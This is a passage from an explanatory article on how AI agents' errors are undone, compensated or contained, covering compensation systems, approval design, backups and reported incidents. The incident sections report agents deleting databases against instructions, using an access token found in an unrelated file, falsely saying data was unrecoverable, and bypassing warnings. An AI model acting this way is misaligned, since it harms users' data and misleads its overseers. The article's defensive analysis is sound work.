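The researchers compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two versions of a plain agent, one with instructions on how to recover. They wrote three tasks with failures that the task description didn't mention. The table shows the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

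| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down briefly | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight task is the most direct test of compensation. The agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the first two must then be cancelled. RAC cancelled them in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none of three with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucination, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. The result is poor for a system meant to handle recovery without relying on the model, since a few lines of conventional code would cancel both flights every time.

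The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM. Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to run, got no reply from its developers, and repaired it themselves. In one extra test without limits on tokens or planning rounds, the repaired version went through ten rounds of replanning, made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it gave up. A needless cancellation in a simulation only uses tokens, but a real hotel might charge for it.

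RAC has three weaknesses when an error is found late. It usually starts when a tool reports a failure, and none of the conference agent's tools did. A developer can add a prompt to check for errors of meaning, but that check would have to catch the wrong date. RAC also offsets every action in its log, including those unrelated to the date. Most seriously, if it can't find a way to offset an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that harmless calls, such as printing a line of text, wouldn't stop the agent. But the rule would also treat 200 emails as harmless if the agent had no tool for recalling them.

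### Refusing what nobody can offset

The system that Guo and colleagues built, Planarian, makes the opposite choice. It sits between the agent and a remote service and rejects any request that it can't offset. Their prototype does this for databases:

1. The agent sends a statement that changes some records.
2. Planarian checks whether it knows how to reverse a statement of that kind, and refuses the statement if it doesn't.
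3. It runs three statements as a single transaction. One copies the old rows, one makes the agent's change, and one notes which rows the change affected.
4. It builds the reversing action from these copies and adds it to an undo log.
5. On a rollback, it applies the reversing actions from newest to oldest and then restores the agent's files and running programs.

The researchers recorded an agent's work on 50 database tasks and replayed it with a snapshot after each request. Each database request took 1.3 times as long as usual, but whole tasks took less than 0.3% longer, because such requests are short.

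Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the records the agent uses. This is reasonable when an agent undoes a failed attempt a minute later. But when a mistake stays hidden for days, other people have probably edited the same records, and Planarian would then make the same error as the hotel that returned to 100 free rooms. The researchers measured running time and did not test this case.

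Refusing every action that can't be offset is safe, but it would stop an agent from emailing attendees at all. Atomix, from the previous section, instead requires a separate approval for such actions. An agent that plans events needs a similar mechanism.

STRATUS (2025), a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, reverses any transaction that leaves the system worse than it was before the transaction. This is a good safeguard for recovery, which can easily add damage, but it needs a reliable measure of "worse". A cloud service usually has alarms and error counts that can serve as one. In the conference example, every visible measure improves between step 20 and step 30, as the rooms, the payment and the emails all go through, so the rule would not have caught the mistake.

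### Who writes the compensation

A developer can write a compensating action by hand, a tool's description can name it, software can build it from the old data as Planarian does, or a model can work it out when it is needed.

RAC accepts three of these. It uses the developer's instructions or the tool's description if they exist, and otherwise asks a model. For tool descriptions, Perera and colleagues propose an addition to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents. A tool such as `book_flight` would carry a note that `cancel_flight` offsets it. The tool's developer writes the note once, and every agent that uses the tool can read it. But the note gives only the name of the second tool, so unless the developer supplies its inputs elsewhere, a model has to find them and could pass the wrong confirmation number. The note also has no place for a cancellation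 fee or a deadline, which matter most when an error is found late.

The researchers compared pairs written by hand with pairs found by a model on seven tasks, with three runs each. Each version succeeded in all 21 runs, but another table in the paper gives the model-found version only one success in three on one of those tasks. The test was also weak, because success evidently didn't depend on having the right compensations. On two other tasks, the hand-written version averaged 6 and 3.3 compensations per run and the model-found version made none, yet both completed the tasks. Neither these tests nor Planarian's measure how often a compensation is itself wrong.

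| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, by hand | Can include fees, deadlines and special cases | Somebody has to write and test one for every tool |
| Tool description | One note serves every agent | Names the tool but not its inputs or terms |
| Old data | Restores the exact values | Overwrites later changes, and needs access to the data |
| Model, when needed | Works with any tool | May choose the wrong tool or booking, or find nothing |

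Compensations for payments and bookings seem worth writing by hand, since an agent uses only a few such tools and each mistake costs money. A model could draft them, as long as a developer tests them before the agent makes any real booking. If the choice of compensation is left until step 45, it will be an unchecked guess made in the middle of a problem.

### When a compensation fails

A compensation can fail like any other action. The hotel's site may be down, or its staff may have changed the booking by hand so that the old confirmation number no longer works. Repeating the request doesn't help if the cause is still there. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe such a system as stuck because it can neither finish the saga nor undo it.

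One of their remedies is an alternative version that achieves the same result in a different way. For the hotel, this could be an email to the reservations desk. Alternatives help a lot when recovery has many parts. If an error takes five compensations to offset and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only 77% of the time. If each also has an alternative that works in 80% of the cases where the first version fails, each compensation succeeds 99% of the time, and all five succeed 95% of the time.

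A failed compensation shouldn't stop others that don't depend on it. RAC's published algorithm appears to end the rollback at the first failure and send an error report to the user. If the refund request failed, RAC would never reach the reservation, and the hotel would keep holding 40 rooms for the wrong night. A harness should instead mark the refund as failed, continue with the rest and come back to it. If a request times out, the harness should treat the outcome as unknown and look it up as already described, so it doesn't request the same refund twice.

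Garcia-Molina and Salem's other remedy is to have a person repair the fault and then continue the saga. They call this inelegant but practical, since a waiting saga holds no locks and delays nobody else. But the conference committee has less time, because the hotel's cancellation terms may get worse while the problem waits for a person, and attendees may buy more tickets for 3 April until the correction goes out. The harness should therefore tell the person about any deadline.

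Hoare's rule is that a program must raise an explicit exception if a transaction can neither succeed nor restore its starting conditions. An agent's harness should hand over to a person then, and also in some cases where a compensation would technically work:

- The compensation costs money that nobody has authorised, such as the $150 fee.
- Other people have relied on the result, for instance by booking flights that arrive on 2 April, and cancelling the rooms would leave them without a bed.
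- The evidence about what is correct still conflicts. If the venue says 4 March and a committee member says 3 April, cancelling either booking could be a second mistake.
- The hotel refuses, or offers terms that the stored compensation didn't anticipate.

Agents can also hand requests to humans too readily. In customer-service tests by Perera and colleagues, an agent could pass a request to a human and still count as successful. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM scored 100% this way but completed only 2% of the requests, while RAC scored 99% and completed 99%. An organisation that looked only at the success rate would not know that SagaLLM was leaving nearly all the work to its staff.

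The person who takes over needs more than an error message. For the conference, the harness could provide a short list from the effect log: the date correction has gone to 200 people, the hotel still holds 40 rooms for 3 April under a given confirmation number, the request to move the booking failed twice, and cancelling today would return $500. A committee member can then settle the matter in one phone call.

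## Actions that cannot be undone

The hotel will move the conference booking for a fee, but once 200 people have read an email, no compensating action can undo that. Some effects cannot be reversed by any rollback or refund, and the reasons vary.

| Why the effect lasts | Example | What can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has read the information | The agent posts a password in a public channel | Changing the password, so that the old one is useless |
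| The data and all its backups are gone | The agent deletes a customer database and its snapshots | Rebuilding the data from other records |
| A payment has settled | The agent sends a bank transfer to the wrong supplier | A refund, if the supplier agrees or a court orders one |
| Something physical has changed | A laboratory robot mixes the wrong chemicals | Throwing the batch away and starting again |
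| Other people have acted on it | An attendee buys a train ticket for 3 April | A correction and an offer to pay for the ticket |

One action can have several of these effects at different times. The email at step 30 gave attendees a wrong date as soon as they opened it, but it cost them money only when they began to buy tickets.

### The same deletion, reversible or not

Until late April 2026, the cloud host Railway let customers undo the deletion of a storage volume for 48 hours if they had deleted it on its website, but not if they had used its API, the interface that programs use. On 13 April, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked for help in *Postgres volume lost* after deleting the wrong volume through the API and losing a production database. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Less than three weeks later, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard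 SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that the API now held deleted volumes for 48 hours too. The same instruction became reversible because the host had prepared for mistakes.

Reversibility also depends on who is trying to reverse the action. Waghmare and Sufi judge it by the recovery mechanisms available to the person or program that acted, so a deletion can be final for a customer while the host still has a copy. Reversibility can also change over time, as the hotel's refund terms showed. *Revisable by Design* gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 and treats it as fixed by the task's tools before the run begins. The ratio works as a planning estimate, but it can't account for a cancellation deadline that passes during the run.

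Waghmare and Sufi warn against treating reversibility as a measure of severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. The second case below is an example.

### What people got back in four reported losses

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the app's database, despite his instruction to change nothing. The agent then told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin's account is the better evidence.

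Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The public documentation would have been enough, since The Stack (2025) quotes a quick-start guide stating that a rollback also reverts database changes. The Stack also doubts that "production" was the right word for a quickly built test project. The harm was small, but a user who trusted the agent would have given up on data that one command could restore. An agent's statement that an action cannot be undone may be wrong, and is worth checking against the documentation or with the host.

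In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent met a credential problem in the test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single API call that took nine seconds. Deleting the volume, which held the production database, also deleted the volume's backups. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old.

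After Crane restored the backup, customers who had signed up in the three months since it was made no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe was still billing them. That Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that on 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane posted that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation that it keeps off-site copies of all customers' data in case of disasters, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups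 look unavailable. If so, the customer who was told on 13 April that the loss was permanent might also have got the data back. PocketOS recovered all its data, but this could not undo the Saturday its customers had spent without it, and PocketOS presumably had to merge the recovered database with the bookings they had entered since the deletion.

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database and let it repair the database's structure unsupervised. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran a Prisma command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties at the start of every run. The agent supplied the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables.

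The agent reported the damage itself within minutes, but this didn't help much because the command had already removed what a rollback would need. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) lists the losses as almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison pages, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Prisma had also rebuilt the database structure from outdated files, so two tables missing from those files were lost completely. Backups covered part of the data, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest from other sources.

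**A television series, October 2026.** The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series weeks before its premiere on 22 November. Gil (2026) repeated the claim in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. The broadcaster TV4 then investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. Although this wasn't an agent error, the same kind of recovery could work after one. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, and the premiere moved to 2027. An agent's harness can make it possible to redo lost work in this way by never letting the agent delete its source material.

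### How often agents do something final

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) roughly estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers had Claude, the company's model, classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's API.

If each step had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 30% of 45-step runs would contain at least one irreversible step. In practice, irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. A coding agent can edit files all day without taking one, while a customer-service agent may send an email in every run.

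The 0.8% figure is probably too low for an agent that plans events. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and agents that make many small edits make up a large share of a sample of individual calls. Claude also had to infer reversibility from each call's context, without seeing what happened next or whether the action was real. One cluster of calls moved containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory, but the researchers could not tell whether the laboratory was real. The figure also doesn't reflect how much each call affects, so an email to 200 people counts the same as an email to one.

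By comparison, Waghmare and Sufi put 21% of the tools they sorted in their most severe class. Their figure is based on what agents could do and Anthropic's on what agents did, and agents call file readers far more often than payment tools.

### Whether a model can tell beforehand

To stop only irreversible actions, a harness has to recognise them in advance. *POLAR*, a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, compares its method with a simple alternative. The alternative gives a model the kind of service the agent provides, the tool's name and its arguments, and asks for a one-word answer, "reversible" or "irreversible".

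That question omits most of the information needed to answer it. Railway's deletion call kept the same name and arguments when a change to its API made deletions reversible. In the July 2026 case, the model would also have needed to know that the address in the command belonged to a live database. Emptying a shadow database is harmless, but the agent was mistaken about which database it was emptying.

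*POLAR* instead uses relations between tools that somebody has written down, along with a snapshot of the current state. It scores how much of an action could be reversed:

| What the records contain | Score |
|---|---|
| A tool that exactly reverses the action | w |
| A tool that compensates with some loss | w · (1 − loss) |
| A reversal with a time limit | w before the limit, 0 after it |
| An action that uses something up or has an outside effect | 0 |

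Here w is a weight attached to the record itself. Suppose w is 1 and losing half the hotel deposit has a weight of 0.5. Cancelling then scores 1 during the free week and 0.5 on 21 January, and the email to attendees always scores 0. These scores have a better basis than a one-word guess, but a person has to describe every tool and keep the descriptions up to date. For example, a record of Railway's API from mid-April would have been wrong by May.

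The evidence on how well models judge reversibility is thin and mostly discouraging. Replit's agent said a deletion was final when it could be reversed. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain its deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only the test environment would be affected. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion is consistent with this one. Only about half of Waghmare and Sufi's repeat ratings, most of which began as AI proposals, matched the originals. A cautious harness would use a model's opinion only to add actions to the list of those needing approval, never to remove them.

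### Making fewer actions final

Making an action reversible is often easier than predicting that it can't be undone. Delayed deletion does this by hiding data first and destroying it later. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) describes a version in which customers choose how long Amazon's cloud keeps a deleted volume.

Archives need a longer delay than live data because people take longer to notice that they are missing. Someone will notice a missing booking database within minutes, so 48 hours is generous. But if staff open an old archive about once a month, at random times, the chance that anyone looks within 48 hours of its deletion is about 6%. The agent also must not have permission to empty the bin.

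Backups, like checkpoints, need to be out of the agent's reach. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* recommends storing them separately, ideally in another account or with another vendor, and attributes PocketOS's survival to a copy the agent could not reach. Railway has since begun delaying the deletion of backups as well.

Backups also expire, which matters when an error corrupts data without deleting it. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. A customer who uses all three schedules is covered as follows:

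| Time until somebody finds the error | Schedule certain to have a backup from before it | Sound changes lost from before the error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 days | Daily | 1 day |
| Up to 20 days | Weekly | 7 days |
| Up to 59 days | Monthly | 30 days |
| 60 to 89 days | None, though a monthly one may reach back far enough | 30 days, if one does |
| More than 89 days | None | Everything |

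After 50 days, few organisations would restore the whole database and lose everything added since. They would copy individual records out of the backup.

Software makers can also remove dangerous commands. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues on behalf of Prisma that warnings don't stop agents, partly because the warning text often includes the option that bypasses it, and an agent trying to finish its task then uses that option. Prisma's new version has no reset command and needs no shadow database, and approval of a destructive change covers only the operations listed. Madden is promoting a product, but the argument about warnings seems right. Madden concedes that no tool can restrain a program that holds the production credentials and connects directly to the database.

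The credentials therefore need limits of their own. The token the PocketOS agent found was meant only for managing web addresses, yet it could delete anything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that the setup steered customers towards the broadest one. A token that worked only in the test environment would have made the agent's guess harmless.

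Spending limits do the same for payments. If the conference agent paid with a card limited to $1,200, the hotel could collect its $1,000 deposit, but a restored agent could not pay a second one. The limit would not prevent a booking for the wrong date, because the deposit is the same for 3 April as for 4 March. A spending limit caps the loss from mistakes nobody has thought of, without anyone having to judge each payment.

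### Asking a person first

Some actions cannot be undone, however well the organisation prepares. A person can approve each of these actions, but the number of requests makes this difficult. If an organisation runs 1,000 tasks of 45 steps each and 0.8% of the steps are irreversible, there will be 360 requests to review. At 20 seconds each, the reviews would take two hours.

| What a person reviews | Requests | Reviewing time |
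|---|---|---|
| Every step | 45,000 | 250 hours |
| Irreversible steps only, perfectly identified | 360 | 2 hours |
| Those, plus 5% of the others flagged by mistake | 2,592 | 14.4 hours |

In the last row, which is the realistic case, only about one request in seven would concern an irreversible action. A reviewer who finds that the other six don't matter will probably start approving requests without reading them. A fixed list of irreversible actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and external emails to more than ten recipients, produces fewer false alarms than a classifier, but it misses any irreversible action that isn't on the list.

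In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that rules should not require approval of every action, and that people need to be able to step in when it matters. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the reviewing times above also support it.

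Monitoring an agent works only if there is time to interrupt it, and nobody could have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. A sensible approach is to have people monitor reversible work and to require approval for the few actions that cannot be undone. For the conference email, the approver should see both the email and the sentence in the brief that the date is based on.

Anthropic found that a person was involved in 73% of calls, but describes this figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement was lower on complex tasks, at 67% compared with 87% on the simplest ones, and errors can go unnoticed for longest in long, complex tasks.

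### Containment, notice and restitution

When an action that cannot be undone goes wrong, the first priority is to prevent further damage. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes does more damage while trying to fix it. Someone should therefore stop the agent and withdraw its credentials before attempting any repair. If data has disappeared, they should also stop other programs from writing to the same storage, since new data may overwrite what a specialist could still recover.

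When an action cannot be undone, the people affected need to be told promptly, because the largest remaining harm often comes from what they do before they find out. If a rental company learns on Friday evening that bookings have been lost, it can phone its customers before they arrive at the counter on Saturday morning.

Restitution makes up for a loss without reversing it. Masad promised to refund Lemkin and investigate what had happened, according to NDTV (2025). Refunding a software subscription is easy but would cover very little of a real business's losses. Crane said he had contacted lawyers.

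Some payments can be reversed under the law. A chargeback is a card payment that the cardholder's bank takes back from the seller, usually because of fraud, a duplicate charge, a wrong amount or goods that never arrived. The hotel did what the agent asked, so the committee would have no good grounds for a chargeback over the date. If the hotel had charged twice for one reservation, the committee would have a strong case. But if a restored agent had made two reservations, the hotel could point to two orders. Late discovery also matters because US law gives credit card holders 60 days from the first statement containing a billing error to dispute it in writing.

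The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, has a rule on errors in automated transactions. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system can escape the transaction if all of these hold:

- The system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- The individual notifies the other side promptly on learning of it.
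- The individual returns or destroys what they received, as the other side reasonably instructs.
- They have not benefited from it.

The rule protects people who make errors while dealing with someone else's software. If an attendee typed 20 places when she meant 2, and the committee's agent gave her no chance to correct the number, she could probably cancel. The rule fits poorly here because the committee's own agent made the error while dealing with the hotel. The hotel's website probably also showed a summary before the agent confirmed, which would defeat the claim. That leaves the committee with the ordinary law of mistake and the hotel's terms. The same Act allows two automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed it, so "our agent did it" is unlikely to be a defence. It is still uncertain how courts will apply this 1999 law to language models.

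### The train tickets

The venue's reply arrives on 21 January. The real date, 4 March, is 42 days away, and attendees believe they have 72. By then, suppose that 50 of them have bought train tickets for 3 April:

| Ticket | Attendees | Cost of putting it right, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable | 30 | $0 | $0 |
| Exchangeable for a fee | 12 | $20 | $240 |
| Not refundable | 8 | $90 | $720 |

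The total is $960, more than six times the hotel's fee for moving the booking. If attendees keep buying the same mix of tickets at five a day, each day without a correction adds about $96.

The correction therefore goes out before the agent settles the hotel. The agent that got the date wrong writes this email too, and nobody can recall it once it is sent, so a committee member reads it before the harness releases it. The subject line, "The conference is on 4 March, not 3 April", has the months in words because "03/04" caused the original error. In the message, the agent tells people not to buy anything for April, offers to pay exchange fees and lost fares, and asks for a reply.

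The agent writes to all 200 people, including those who had declined, because someone who was busy on 3 April may be free on 4 March.

After two days, 150 recipients have replied. The agent sends the other 50 a second message, and committee members telephone the speakers among them. The harness adds each reply and reimbursement to the effect log so that a later session doesn't reimburse the same ticket twice.

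One attendee agreed to teach a course on 4 March because she believed the date was free, and her students have already made arrangements. The committee can refund her ticket, apologise and send her a recording.
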